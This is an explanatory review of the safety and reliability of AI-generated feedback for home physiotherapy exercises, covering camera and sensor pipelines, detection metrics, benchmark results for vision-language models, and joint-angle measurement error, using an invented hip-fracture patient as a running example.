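# Safety and reliability of exercise feedback written by language models in home physiotherapy

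## How a language model gives feedback on home exercises

Physiotherapists use exercise to help people recover from injuries and operations and manage long-term conditions. Patients do much of this exercise alone at home between appointments, following a home exercise programme in which a physiotherapist sets the exercises, doses and precautions. Researchers have recently begun to connect cameras and body-worn sensors to language models, which are AI systems that produce text, so that patients can get feedback on their movement without a clinician present.

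The exercises are usually simple. Brennan, Dorronzoro Zubiete and Caulfield (2019), in *Feedback Design in Targeted Exercise Digital Biofeedback Systems for Home Rehabilitation*, describe programmes made up largely of specific movements, prescribed in sets and repetitions, which the patient repeats and makes harder over time to build strength, range of movement or function. *Effects of a Home‐Based Physical Rehabilitation Program on Tibial Bone Structure* (2019) describes a year-long programme in which the exercises for people recovering from a hip fracture included rising from a chair, squatting and lifting the leg out to the side. A physiotherapist visited each home five or six times. At three strengthening sessions a week, that left roughly 150 sessions in the year with no professional present.

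Many patients do less than their home programme prescribes. *Rehabilitation Engineering Research Center on Mobile Rehabilitation* (2025), a conference report, says that adherence to home programmes is low and short-lived. It also says that clinicians sometimes prescribe more sessions and repetitions than they expect patients to complete, hoping they will at least do some. Software that treats every skipped set as a failure would therefore hold some patients to a target their clinicians never expected them to meet.

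The example from here on is an invented patient, a 74-year-old woman who had surgery four weeks ago to repair a fractured right hip. She does two exercises alone in front of a tablet: sit-to-stands from a kitchen chair with arms, and standing leg raises to the side with one hand on the worktop.

### What a physiotherapist does while watching

*Effectiveness of Human Versus Computer-Based Instructions for Exercise* (Durst, Roesel and colleagues, 2020) compared a physiotherapist with a tablet app in 54 people with hip osteoarthritis. The app did not use a language model. The physiotherapist's job was to introduce each exercise, correct poor execution, adjust the intensity and tell participants what to do if pain increased. Participants rated their exertion and pain out of ten after every set. If pain rose, she first checked the movement, then lowered the intensity, and only then dropped the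 exercise. The trial excluded anyone who had had leg surgery in the previous three months, so the example patient could not have taken part.

A pain score alone does not determine how a physiotherapist should change treatment. In the protocol for a trial after knee replacement, *Does the addition of hip strengthening exercises improve outcomes* (2016), when the score is five or more, the physiotherapist uses clinical reasoning to decide whether to reduce the exercises that aggravate the pain or add hands-on treatment.

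The harder part of watching is noticing compensatory movements, which a patient uses to get round weakness, pain or stiffness. The review *Changes in lower limb muscle strength and corresponding gait changes* (2026) reports that people walking after a hip fracture shift their weight off the injured leg as quickly as they can. The example patient may well do the same when she rises from her chair, pushing up through her left leg and both arms, and she will still complete the stand. Timing the exercise can easily miss this kind of compensation. In *Functional movement compensations persist in individuals with hip osteoarthritis* (2020), patients one year after hip replacement completed five sit-to-stands as fast as a control group, but they still shifted towards the unoperated side in the first two stands.

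After seeing the shift, a physiotherapist asks why it happens. Brennan and colleagues point out that patients often know how to do a movement but can't do it because of pain or weakness. Repeating the instruction doesn't help these patients.

### From the camera to the clinician's record

*Perception, assessment, and coaching* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of camera-based rehabilitation, divides the software's work into the three stages in its title. Faults are easier to trace if the work is divided into five steps: capturing the movement, describing it, judging it against the prescription, advising the patient, and keeping a record for the clinician. An error at any step passes to the next. The review found that fewer studies complete the whole process than work on its early parts.

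The recording limits what the later steps can use. A tablet in front of the chair records a sideways shift of the hips well but a forward lean of the trunk badly, and a tablet at the side does the reverse. Ye and colleagues report that software often mistakes wheelchair armrests and walking frames for extra arms, which is a problem for patients who need this equipment.

In the description step, the software turns the images into joint angles or a sentence about the movement. In the judgement step, it compares that description with what the physiotherapist prescribed. *Agentic AI for Personalized Physiotherapy* (Dharmaratnakar, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear account of these steps in a Google prototype that its developers have not yet tried on patients. In its example, a note for someone with a torn shoulder tendon limits sideways arm raises to 90 degrees. A language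 model extracts the joint, the direction and the limit from the note. The camera software calculates the arm's angle at least 30 times a second, and fixed rules compare it with the limit, allowing five degrees either way. The patient receives a warning above 95 degrees, "Raise your arm slightly higher" below 85, and "Perfect form. Hold." in between.

The physiotherapist's note set a maximum angle, but the algorithm uses it as a target. A patient who stops at 80 degrees, comfortably within her limit, gets an instruction to go higher, and she gets praise at 94 degrees, which is beyond the limit. Dharmaratnakar and colleagues chose fixed rules so that a language model could not override a safety limit with made-up advice. The rules may well achieve that, but they offer no protection when the program treats a maximum as a target. The word "perfect" is also poorly supported, since the algorithm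 checks only one angle and the patient could be leaning her trunk to reach it.

A model can give poor advice even when the description it receives is accurate. In *UbiPhysio*, an early system of this kind, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 (the August 2023 version) a written description of a person who bent her knees to get through a side bend. The model told her to keep her knees straight, and repeated this advice if she kept bending them. They note that a physiotherapist would at that point suggest doing the exercise on a chair. They therefore collected direct corrections and easier alternatives for each exercise from physiotherapists, and gave these to the model along with the description. The model then suggested sitting down.

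The software can also use its record of the patient's exercises to report to the physiotherapist. *Enhancing home rehabilitation through AI-driven virtual assistants* (Olawade, Adeleye and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that alert the physiotherapist when a patient keeps making the same mistake or stops progressing. The usefulness of such an alert depends on what the software stored. In *Clinician-Directed Large Language Model Software Generation for Therapeutic Interventions in Physical Rehabilitation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2025), 20 physical and occupational therapists wrote exercises for a standardised patient, a person trained to act as a patient. A language model converted the exercises into software that instructed her, monitored her and reported back. The report marked each instruction complete or incomplete, and some therapists objected that this hid how she had moved and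 what compensations she had used. Such a report would mark the example patient's lopsided sit-to-stands as complete.

### Two designs

The software can produce its description and judgement in two quite different ways.

In the direct design, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, judges the video itself. *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (Li, Kamalakannan and colleagues, 2025) used this design on videos of stroke survivors and healthy people. Software picks still frames from the video and sends them to the model with a written question, the prompt. The model converts both into tokens, the numerical units it works on, and generates a text reply. A clinician can ask about any movement in ordinary words, and nobody has to collect a training set of patients doing that exercise. This is useful because patient data is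 scarce, and the largest public dataset of the kind Li and colleagues needed holds 51 people.

The choice of frames affects which movements the model can detect. To identify which activity a video showed, Li and colleagues sent eight frames from the whole recording. For a 40-second set of ten sit-to-stands, that would be one frame every five seconds, or fewer than one per repetition, and the moment when the hips slide sideways could easily fall between two frames. For finer movements, Li and colleagues cut the video into segments of about half a second and took eight frames from each, which required many more calls to the model.

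In the measure-first design, pose estimation software locates the body's joints in each image, and the system calculates angles from their positions before the language model writes feedback. Tang, Abedi and colleagues (2025), in *Rehabilitation Exercise Quality Assessment and Feedback Generation Using Large Language Models*, started from existing recordings of joint positions and reduced them to a few features per exercise. For sit-to-stand, they used the lean of the trunk, the bend of the hip and the stability of the pelvis. GPT-4o received these numbers, decided whether the repetition was correct and then, prompted to act as a physiotherapist, wrote the advice. None of the three features directly measures how much weight each leg carries, which is what the example patient's physiotherapist would most like to know.

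Systems that measure the movement first differ in how they judge it. The Google prototype uses fixed rules, while Tang and colleagues' system uses the language model, which sometimes made up a limit for a joint angle when its prompt didn't include one.

Some systems combine the direct use of video with measurements. *From 3D Pose to Prose* (Ji, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a fitness coach whose language model receives features from the video together with measured angles and a list of faults, such as a right knee bent to 85 degrees where the exercise requires 90. Making the model's words depend on measurements that someone can check is called grounding. If a patient is told that a knee bent too little, a clinician can look up the angle and see whether the measurement, the required value or the wording was at fault. With a purely direct system, the clinician has only the video and the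 sentence to check. The required value can still be wrong in a grounded system, though. This coach compares each repetition with a curated reference movement, and a reference suited to a fitness class could be quite wrong for a hip four weeks after surgery.

### Results, descriptions and corrections

Feedback on results is about the outcome of a movement, such as "you've done eight sit-to-stands, with two to go." Feedback on performance is about how the patient moved, and may describe an error ("your weight is moving onto your left leg") or prescribe a correction ("press evenly through both feet as you stand"). *Automating provision of feedback to stroke patients* (2022) gives a typical correction from the clinic, where a therapist notices a patient bending her trunk to reach an object and advises her to keep her back against the chair.

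Brennan and colleagues found 13 home exercise systems that researchers had tested on patients by July 2019, before language models were used in the field. All 13 gave feedback on results, and five gave nothing else. Seven gave descriptive feedback without telling patients what to change. A language model can generate a correction for any fault without anyone having to write it beforehand. This makes errors riskier, because a patient who follows a wrong correction changes how she moves, whereas she may ignore a wrong description.

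More feedback is not always better. Ye and colleagues cite the guidance hypothesis from research on motor learning, which holds that people who receive constant correction come to rely on it and attend less to their own bodies. They also describe an order of priority in which feedback addresses dangerous movements first, then the main goal of the exercise, then refinements. Both ideas are plausible, but Ye and colleagues found little direct evidence from camera-based rehabilitation on whether feedback about how a patient moves works better than feedback about results alone.

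### Counting right and wrong feedback

A form error is a departure from the prescribed way of doing an exercise. Researchers measure how well a system finds form errors by comparing its results with those of a physiotherapist or another trusted standard. In the invented counts below, the example patient does 100 sit-to-stands, 20 of which contain a form error. "Positive" means a form error is present.

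| | Form error present | Movement acceptable |
|---|---:|---:|
| System reports an error | 15 | 16 |
| System reports no error | 5 | 64 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real form errors that the system reports (15 of 20, or 75%). Specificity is the share of acceptable movements that it accepts (64 of 80, or 80%). Precision is the share of reported errors that are real (15 of 31, or 48%). Slightly more than half of the corrections the patient hears are therefore unwarranted. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity (77.5%).

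Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 79%. A tablet that never reported an error would score 80% on the same patient, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%, the average of 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity.

If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, precision also falls as the patient improves, so she should trust the corrections less. When only five repetitions in 100 contain an error, precision is about 16%, and roughly five corrections in six are false.

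Published figures need careful interpretation because some researchers reverse the positive and negative categories. Tang and colleagues count a correct movement as a positive. Kim and colleagues define sensitivity as the share of successful movements that the software recognised, which is closer to specificity as defined here. The counts also exclude the wording of the feedback, so a system that flags a bad repetition but attributes the error to the wrong joint is still credited with a correct detection.

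### How a patient can come to harm

Two kinds of harm correspond to cells of the table. A missed error is a form error that the system fails to report. If the example patient spends weeks standing up on her left leg, her right leg doesn't get the work the exercise was meant to give it. A false correction is an instruction to change a movement that was already acceptable. If the system tells her to lift her leg higher when it was already high enough, she may tilt her trunk or lose her balance while holding the worktop with one hand.

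The remaining harms need other tests. The exercise or its dose may be unsuitable for her however well she performs it, for instance if the software moves her on to single-leg squats. *Using Large Language Models to Enhance Exercise Recommendations and Physical Activity* (2025), a scoping review of 11 studies, describes it as inappropriate for patients to use language models directly for exercise recommendations. The dose can also increase by accident. Therapists in Kim and colleagues' study pointed out that when software fails to detect a completed movement, the patient may hold the position for longer than intended, risking fatigue or strain.

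She may also have a red flag, which is a symptom or event that may indicate a serious condition and needs clinical assessment. A swollen, painful calf could mean a blood clot, and sudden groin pain with an inability to put weight on the leg could mean that the repair has failed. If she did ten leg raises with good form despite a swollen calf, a model that approved all ten would be scored as correct each time, even if it missed the swelling.

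False reassurance can be worse than no feedback. Suppose a patient's hip hurts more each day and she is wondering whether to call the clinic. The tablet displays "Perfect form", so she puts off the call, and her physiotherapist sees a week of completed sets in the record but no sign of the pain.

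## Errors when a model describes movement straight from video

A vision-language model that judges an exercise directly from video works from a limited number of still images. Researchers have tested such models on stroke survivors, healthy volunteers and people in fitness videos, and most of the models did little better than guessing. The newest models answer general questions about video very well, but they still judge exercise form only modestly better than chance.

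### How frames become words

Li and colleagues describe how video is processed in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that anyone can download and run. The software takes eight frames, sorts them into four pairs, and cuts each pair into square patches 14 pixels wide. An encoder converts the resulting 15,600 patches into numbers, and a further step merges them four at a time into 3,900 tokens. The model writes its answer from these tokens and the prompt, one token at a time.

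If the example patient nearly fills the height of the picture, each token covers a patch of the scene about 8 centimetres wide. A token can carry some detail from inside its patch, but a hip that slides 3 centimetres to the left changes very little of the model's input. Training probably doesn't help either, because these models learn from very large collections of images paired with text, and a caption is far more likely to mention that a woman is getting up from a chair than which leg she is using.

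When a model receives only selected frames from a video, those frames may not show the patient's mistake. *Adaptive Framework for Ambient Intelligence in Rehabilitation Assistance* (Baranyi, Csibi and colleagues, 2025) used 263 videos in which a physiotherapist acted out mistakes in exercises for people with a knee replacement. Software compared each video with a correct performance and picked out the frame that differed most. In 29 of the videos (11%), two reviewers could not see the mistake in the chosen frame. One of these mistakes was standing with the back foot too closely in line with the front foot, which makes balancing harder.

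Sending more frames has helped little. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen3.5-27B on *FitAQA*, a test built from fitness videos. Raising the rate from one frame per second to eight increased the model's accuracy on questions about visible posture and movement from 44.3% to 46.4%, but made it worse at detecting errors.

Newer models can process video of a whole session. In *VideoNexus* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash received entire videos at one frame per second, up to 2,048 frames, which is enough for 34 minutes of exercise. At that rate, however, the model receives only two frames of a patient who takes two seconds to stand up.

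The models that Li and colleagues tested could process only a few frames at once, so each half-second segment went to the model separately. When a hand briefly disappeared behind an object, the answer could change from one segment to the next. Short segments also hide the patient's pace, and without it the models struggled to tell a slow movement from holding still. In a leg raise, for example, a model might confuse lowering the leg slowly with keeping it up. Adding the previous segment's answer to the prompt did not solve the problem.

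A single camera also flattens the scene. Li and colleagues found that models sometimes reported a grasp when a hand was only hovering near an object. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a similar mistake in *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026), falsely reporting contact much more often than the open model Qwen2.5-72B. The same difficulty would arise every time the example patient's tablet films a sit-to-stand. She may be pushing hard on the arms of the chair or just holding her hands above them, and her legs do much more work in the second case.

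### Tests on stroke survivors

Li and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence from patients. They had videos of 51 stroke survivors and 29 healthy people, but most of their tests used a smaller group. For the main counting test, they ran 15 open models on 90 videos of ten people, five healthy and five with mild or moderate impairment after a stroke. The participants did nine tasks, such as combing their hair and pouring a drink. Trained annotators had marked 4,059 small arm movements of five kinds, including reaching for an object, carrying it and holding it still. For each half-second of video, a model answered whether the hand was moving and whether it was grasping something, and fixed rules turned the answers into a count.

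The counting error is the sum of the miscounts for the five kinds of movement, divided by the true number of movements. Every model had an error of at least 65%. Li and colleagues' baseline, which generated a random sequence from the usual order of movements without using the video, had an error of 63%. The baseline had an unfair advantage because its statistics came from the same 90 videos, but a model with access to the video should still beat it comfortably. The same rules gave an error of only 11% when applied to the true answers to the two questions, so most of the error came from the models' answers.

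One of the better models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, detected movement and grasping fairly well in most activities when the software cropped the picture around the hand. But its answers kept switching, and it reported between 1.5 and 4 times as many separate movements as there were. When counting repetitions, a single wrong "not moving" halfway through a sit-to-stand can turn one repetition into two.

The same model confused left and right. Li and colleagues tested this on five healthy people, who moved a toilet roll around a table with one hand while the other hand stayed still. They named one hand in the prompt and told the model to ignore the other. In more than 60% of cases, the model reported that the still hand was moving. Cropping helped somewhat, but not when the hands overlapped. The test covered only hands, but if the model also confuses legs, the example patient could lift her left leg and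 get credit for exercising her right.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model could judge how severely a stroke had affected someone. They used the Fugl-Meyer Assessment, in which an expert scores each of 33 arm and hand movements from 0 to 2. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 899 videos of 24 stroke survivors and four healthy people. Its predicted totals barely changed between the most and least impaired people, and its average error was about the same as if it had given every movement a 1.

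In one of these videos, a patient with severe impairment tried to raise an arm but hardly moved it. The correct score was 0, but the model described a movement that had not happened and reported success. Li and colleagues don't report how often the model invents movements. Even if it is rare, this error is serious in home exercise, because patients who can't do the movement most need someone to notice.

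Tuning the prompt to the model improved results. Li and colleagues asked a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which of the nine activities each video showed, using 640 videos of all 51 stroke survivors and 18 healthy people. With an ordinary prompt, it got 53.4% right. They then checked how the model described objects in videos of two other people and changed the prompt to match, for example by replacing "comb" with "small rectangular object". Accuracy rose to 77.5%. Two larger models from the same family got only 56.4% and 64.7% right with the same prompt, so a developer who switches to a newer model may have to tune the prompt again.

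The researchers built a system to count movements in two repetitive tasks, moving a toilet roll around a table and moving it on and off a shelf. The system combined tuned prompts with pose estimation software, which found the hand and cropped the picture around it, and it smoothed out isolated changes in the model's answers. Across 20 people, the counting error was 40%, compared with 120% for the untuned method, which counted far too many movements. The error was close to 20% for healthy people and patients with mild impairment, but higher for moderately and severely impaired patients, whose movements were less regular. Much of the improvement came from the smoothing, without which the error was 101%.

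### The bias towards "correct"

Tests on fitness videos involve movements closer to those in a home exercise programme, but the people filmed are not patients. *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 without extra training. Several of the researchers work at Sword Health, which provides digital physiotherapy.

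The tests used three exercise datasets. LLM-FMS contains still images of 45 people doing movement screening exercises such as deep squats, with questions about body position. EgoExo-Fitness has videos of 12 exercises, which the models checked against one guideline at a time, such as keeping the back straight. Fitness-AQA has videos of people doing squats and overhead presses in a gym, with two possible errors for each exercise. The table gives balanced accuracy. For questions with several possible answers, this is the share of cases the model gets right for each correct answer, averaged across those answers.

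| Dataset | Chance | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLM-FMS (still images) | 43.1% | 60.3% | 47.3% | 44.9% |
| EgoExo-Fitness (videos) | 50.0% | 51.7% | 57.3% | 54.3% |
| Fitness-AQA (videos) | 50.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% | 53.0% |

Only Gemini scored well above chance, and only on still images, where the questions were relatively simple, such as whether the hip was higher or lower than the knee. On videos, no model beat chance by much more than seven points. Versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 that reason at length before answering did no better overall.

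On LLM-FMS and Fitness-AQA, the models reported correct form much more often than it occurred. Monte e Freitas and colleagues suggest that the models rely on what an exercise normally looks like. Some of the models' written reasoning supports this: "The person is in a squat, so the trunk is likely parallel." A model that assumes the usual form will tend to miss compensatory movements, because a patient who compensates still moves in a way that broadly resembles the exercise.

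The wording of the criteria also changed the models' answers. Monte e Freitas and colleagues gave the models the same criteria in two forms, one describing good form (the trunk should be parallel to the calf) and the other describing the mistake (the trunk not being parallel to the calf). On LLM-FMS and EgoExo-Fitness, the positive wording made the models more likely to report correct form, and the negative wording made them more likely to report a fault. On Fitness-AQA, the effect was reversed. Physiotherapists use both forms, as in "keep your weight even" and "don't let your knee fall inward", so a small difference in how they word a programme could change the model's verdict on the same movement.

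Monte e Freitas and colleagues tried many remedies, and none worked reliably. Cropping the picture around the person raised Gemini's score on EgoExo-Fitness from 51.7% to 60.0% but made little difference to most other results. Drawing the joints on the picture rarely helped, and neither did telling the model to look carefully, describe the scene first or reason in fixed steps. Giving the model worked examples slightly improved results on still images but reduced Gemini's score on EgoExo-Fitness to 46.0%, which is worse than guessing.

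The researchers also asked the models to choose the better of two performances, so that a model could not answer "correct" every time. With borderline cases removed, Gemini chose correctly in 80.1% of pairs of still images. On the two sets of exercise videos, it chose correctly in only 51.2% and 52.5% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so the bias towards "correct" explains only part of the errors.

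### Missed errors and false corrections

Zheng and colleagues' test covers a wider range of exercises and shows a trade-off between missed errors and false corrections in two models. It uses 1,976 short clips of people doing 30 bodyweight exercises, including squats, lunges and side-lying leg raises. Sports students labelled the form errors and experts checked the labels. The models answered 2,562 questions, each about whether one aspect of a movement was correct. The right answer was "no" for 58.9% of them.

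The main score is F1, which combines precision and recall in a single number:

F1 = 2 × errors correctly reported ÷ (2 × errors correctly reported + false reports + missed errors)

In the earlier example, the system correctly reported 15 errors, made 16 false reports and missed five errors, so its F1 was 30 ÷ 51, or 59%. Low precision or low recall reduces F1. F1 does not count the acceptable movements that the system correctly accepted.

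| | Recall | Precision | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.3% | 71.9% | 73% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 65.2% | 38% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.5 without the video | 80.6% | 59.2% | 20% | 68% |
| Reporting an error every time | 100% | 58.9% | 0% | 74.2% |

Zheng and colleagues do not report specificity, but it can be calculated from the recall, the precision and the share of questions with an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro found many more errors than GPT-5.5, but it also reported an error in about 62% of the acceptable movements. Both models have a balanced accuracy of about 60%, so they differ mainly in how readily they report an error.

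F1 is a poor guide in this test. A program that always reports an error scores higher than both models, and GPT-5.5 scored higher without the video than with it because it reported errors much more often without it. Gemini's results show that the bias towards "correct" is not universal, but all the other models that Zheng and colleagues tested missed more than half of the errors, and some of the open models missed more than 80%.

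If the same rates held for the example patient, who makes an error in 20 of her 100 sit-to-stands, GPT-5.5 would find about 10 of the 20 errors and give about 22 false corrections. Gemini 3.1 Pro would find about 16 and give about 49 false corrections. Her particular fault may be even harder to detect. When Zheng and colleagues broke down four models' results by type of error, all four had trouble judging whether people were distributing their weight unevenly.

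The models were also poor at finding when an error happened. In longer videos, GPT-5.5 marked an average of 12.4 seconds as faulty, when the real errors lasted 6.9 seconds. In one video, someone running on the spot didn't lift their thighs high enough in the first few repetitions, and the model marked almost the whole exercise as faulty. A patient who had already corrected the mistake would still hear that she was doing the exercise wrong.

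### Seeing the movement and knowing what is correct

A model might miss an error because it can't detect what the person is doing or because it lacks knowledge of good form. Zheng and colleagues wrote their questions in pairs to separate these causes. For the glute bridge, in which a person lies on their back and lifts their hips, one question is whether the heels stay on the floor, which can be answered from the video alone. The other is whether the heel contact is correct, which also requires knowledge of how to do the exercise.

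GPT-5.5 answered 51.2% of the questions about what was visible correctly. Always choosing the description that matched good form would have scored 41.1%.

Zheng and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 the correct description and asked again whether the form was right. Its F1 rose from 57.8% to 94.4%. The extra text alone did not explain the improvement, because F1 was 57.6% when they added only the question about what was visible, and 56.2% when they added the model's own answer. With the correct description and no video, F1 was 95.8%.

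When given a correct description of the movement, GPT-5.5 generally applied the right standard, such as keeping the heels down in a glute bridge, but it often failed to detect from video whether the movement met that standard. This is good evidence that perception is the main limitation for a strong model assessing standard exercises. It is weaker evidence about physiotherapy, because each correct description covered a single aspect of a common exercise and nearly determined the verdict. The test did not cover the knowledge needed to decide, for example, how far a woman should bend her hip four weeks after surgery. Some weaker models also fell short even with the correct description. The F1 of Gemma 4 31B, for example, rose from 27.8% to only 76.3%.

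In 29.8% of the question pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the form correctly but chose the wrong description of what the person was doing. A patient who received that description along with the judgment could correct the wrong thing.

An older experiment with physiotherapy exercises also found that extra information helps. Baranyi and colleagues showed GPT-4 Vision a correct performance and a mistake side by side, and compared its advice with the physiotherapist's correction. With images alone, the advice matched in three of 15 cases. It matched in nine when the model also received joint positions, a list of possible mistakes and the body part to look at. GPT-4 Vision also judged the matches, so these numbers are rough. Baranyi and colleagues concluded that the advice might help a therapist but was far from good enough to give directly to patients. Systems that measure the joints first try to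 provide the missing observations more reliably.

### Newer models

Models have improved quickly at answering general questions about video. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 840 of the hardest questions from existing tests. GPT-6 Astra answered 79.3% correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 71.5%, compared with 55.0% for human volunteers. The models could use software tools to pick out frames, crop them and zoom in. On matched questions, such tools raised the score of another model, Claude Opus 5, by 19.8 points.

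These scores don't show that a model can judge a sit-to-stand. When Song and colleagues sorted the mistakes that Gemini 3.5 Flash made on 76 video tests, the fine details of an action were the leading source of error on 27 tests, more than any other category. They also found that many video tests barely depend on the order of events. Across 51 tests, models typically kept 96% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled. Song and colleagues chose their own questions to resist this shortcut, but a high score on an ordinary video test is weak evidence that a model can follow a movement from start to finish.

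*X-AQA* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models directly on exercise form, using a dataset of videos of seven fitness exercises labelled for good or bad form, one of several datasets in the paper. The score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 for correct movements and the F1 for incorrect ones, so a model can't score well by giving the same answer every time. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.2%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 57.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 56.5%, compared with 48.3% for random guessing. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so only GPT-6.1 Sol is clearly better than chance.

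Current models may be able to beat these scores. Ding and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, and they limited each model to 128 frames per clip. Stronger models with tools for cropping and zooming might do considerably better, as they did on general video questions.

Training on examples of good and bad movement also helps. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on about 40,000 examples from sport, fitness, rehabilitation and other skills such as surgery. They then tested it on five rehabilitation exercises that were not in its training data and compared its scores with those of clinicians. The correlation between the model's rankings and the clinicians' was between 0.18 and 0.50, depending on the exercise, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Before this training, the correlation was zero for all five exercises. A program trained specifically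 on those exercises achieved correlations between 0.54 and 0.76.

Training improved the detection of some errors much more than others. Before training, the model correctly reported no cases of the knees moving too far forward or falling inward in squat videos. After training, its F1 was 81% for knees moving too far forward but only 24% for knees falling inward. The best specialised program in the comparison also scored low on knees falling inward, at 42%.

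## Measuring the joints first and then writing the feedback

If software measures the joint angles first, the language model doesn't have to judge the movement from video alone, but the measurements contain errors too. With healthy people and good recording conditions, software using a single camera is typically off by about 5 to 7 degrees. It can therefore detect a large form error, but it will often miss that a knee stopped 5 degrees short of its target.

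### From images and sensors to joint angles

MediaPipe, a free pose estimation program from Google that many rehabilitation researchers use, marks 33 points on the body in each image. Yue, Gu and Yu (2026), in *Validation of Single-Camera MediaPipe BlazePose for Knee Joint Angle Measurement*, used its points for the hip, knee and ankle to measure how far people bent their knees. The software draws one line from the knee to the hip (a) and another from the knee to the ankle (b), then calculates the angle between them:

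angle = arccos [(a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)]

The top of the fraction is the product of the two lines' horizontal distances plus the product of their vertical distances. The bottom is the product of the lines' lengths. A straight leg gives an angle of 180°. Clinicians report the bend as 180° minus this angle, so a straight leg has a bend of 0°.

This calculation uses a flat picture, so it goes wrong when the leg points partly towards the camera. Suppose the example patient's shin is vertical and her knee is bent by 60°. A camera directly to her side measures 60°. If she turns her chair by 45°, her thigh looks shorter in the picture and the measured bend falls to about 51°. From straight in front, her thigh and shin line up in the picture and the measured bend is 0°.

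Some programs also estimate depth from a single view and calculate the angles in three dimensions. *Monocular Markerless Motion Capture Enables Quantitative Assessment of Upper Extremity Reachable Workspace* (2026) tested this on healthy adults reaching for targets. A camera in front of them was about as good as a laboratory system at recording the share of targets they reached. Most of the error came from movements out of line with the camera's view.

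Body-worn sensors avoid the viewpoint problem. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation speed, and software adds up the rotation over time to work out which way the sensor is facing. The difference in orientation between a sensor on the thigh and one on the shin gives the knee angle. Small errors also add up over time, and Olawade and colleagues list this drift among the main limitations of home systems.

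An inertial sensor can keep working when the camera loses sight of the patient. *An Adaptive IMU–Visual Multimodal Fusion System for Real-Time Exercise Recognition* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two to recognise push-ups, sit-ups and squats in ten young adults. When the camera was behind the person, its software gave no result for 67% of images, including every image of a push-up. The combined system identified 91% of movements from the same direction. The first figure counts single images and the second counts whole movements, so comparing them doesn't show how much the sensor helped. Recognising a squat is also much easier than judging whether it is done well.

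### How large the errors are

Laboratories usually measure movement by sticking reflective markers to the skin and tracking them with several cameras. Compared with this standard, a single phone can be fairly accurate. *Direct Clinical Joint Angle Extraction from Parametric Body Model Rotation Matrices* (2026) gives an average error of 4.8° for OpenCap Monocular, a program that measures 18 joint angles from a smartphone placed at 45° to the person. A newer method had a similar error, probably between 4.3° and 4.8°, in nine people. *MonoMSK* (2025) reports an error of only about 1.9° during a sit-to-stand, but this figure comes from a single illustrative sequence.

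The hip, which matters most to the example patient, seems harder to measure than the knee or ankle. The review *Motion Analysis Technologies for ACL Injury Prevention* describes a test of the program OpenPose on 20 people landing from jumps and changing direction. Typical errors were 3° to 6° at the knee and 4° to 7° at the hip. In one of the 11 studies in *Accuracy and Validity of 3D Markerless Motion Capture Compared to Marker-Based Systems*, errors were smallest at the ankle and largest at the hip.

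Accuracy also depends on the direction of movement. *Biomechanics of Human Motion and Its Clinical Applications*, a review of walking studies, found that camera systems without markers generally measured the hip and knee well when they bent forwards and backwards, but agreement with laboratory systems was only poor to modest for twisting movements. A system may therefore measure the depth of a squat much better than the rotation of a hip.

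Methods still disagree even with more equipment. *Concurrent Validation of a Multi-Camera Markerless Motion Capture System Against Inertial Sensors* compared eight cameras with 17 body-worn sensors in ten healthy people. The two systems typically differed by about 12° at the elbow and by up to 8° at the shoulder, knee and hip.

Yue and colleagues tested conditions closer to home exercise, filming 15 healthy adults aged 20 to 22 with a phone two metres to the side. Two trained raters marked the joints in the same videos, and the researchers compared the resulting knee angles with MediaPipe's. The average error was 7.1° for squats and 6.7° for sit-to-stands, and MediaPipe usually overestimated the bend. Because both methods used the same two-dimensional video, the comparison could not reveal errors caused by the lack of depth.

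The conditions were better than in most homes. The volunteers wore tight, dark clothing and stood in front of a plain, evenly lit wall. Even so, MediaPipe failed to give a sufficiently confident measurement for 23% of sit-to-stands. Three people accounted for 22 of the 33 failures across all the exercises, and 11 of 14 measurements failed for one of these people. Yue and colleagues could not establish why. An app might therefore work well for most patients but hardly work for a few.

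When the researchers kept doubtful measurements instead of discarding them, the root-mean-square error for squats, which gives large errors extra weight, rose from 8.8° to 25.4°. Human raters chose the deepest point of the movement in the main comparison, but an app has to find it by itself. When four volunteers returned about 25 days later, the software took the largest bend in each video without checking its confidence, and their results from the two sessions differed by an average of 35°. With this method, one badly placed joint in one image can make the software report a very deep squat that the person didn't do.

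Moving the camera can help separate faulty repetitions from correct ones. In *Impact of Patient Orientation in Single- and Multi-View Camera Environments*, Jánošová, Lang and colleagues (2026) filmed five volunteers from 29 directions as they did squats and two arm exercises, both correctly and with deliberate mistakes. They gave each repetition an error score and measured the gap between faulty and correct scores. The best camera position widened the gap by 16.9% compared with the usual front view, and a second camera widened it by up to another 13.1%. These percentages describe the gap between scores, so they can't be converted into a share of form errors found. Two-dimensional measurements from a well-placed camera often separated correct and faulty repetitions better than three-dimensional estimates from one camera.

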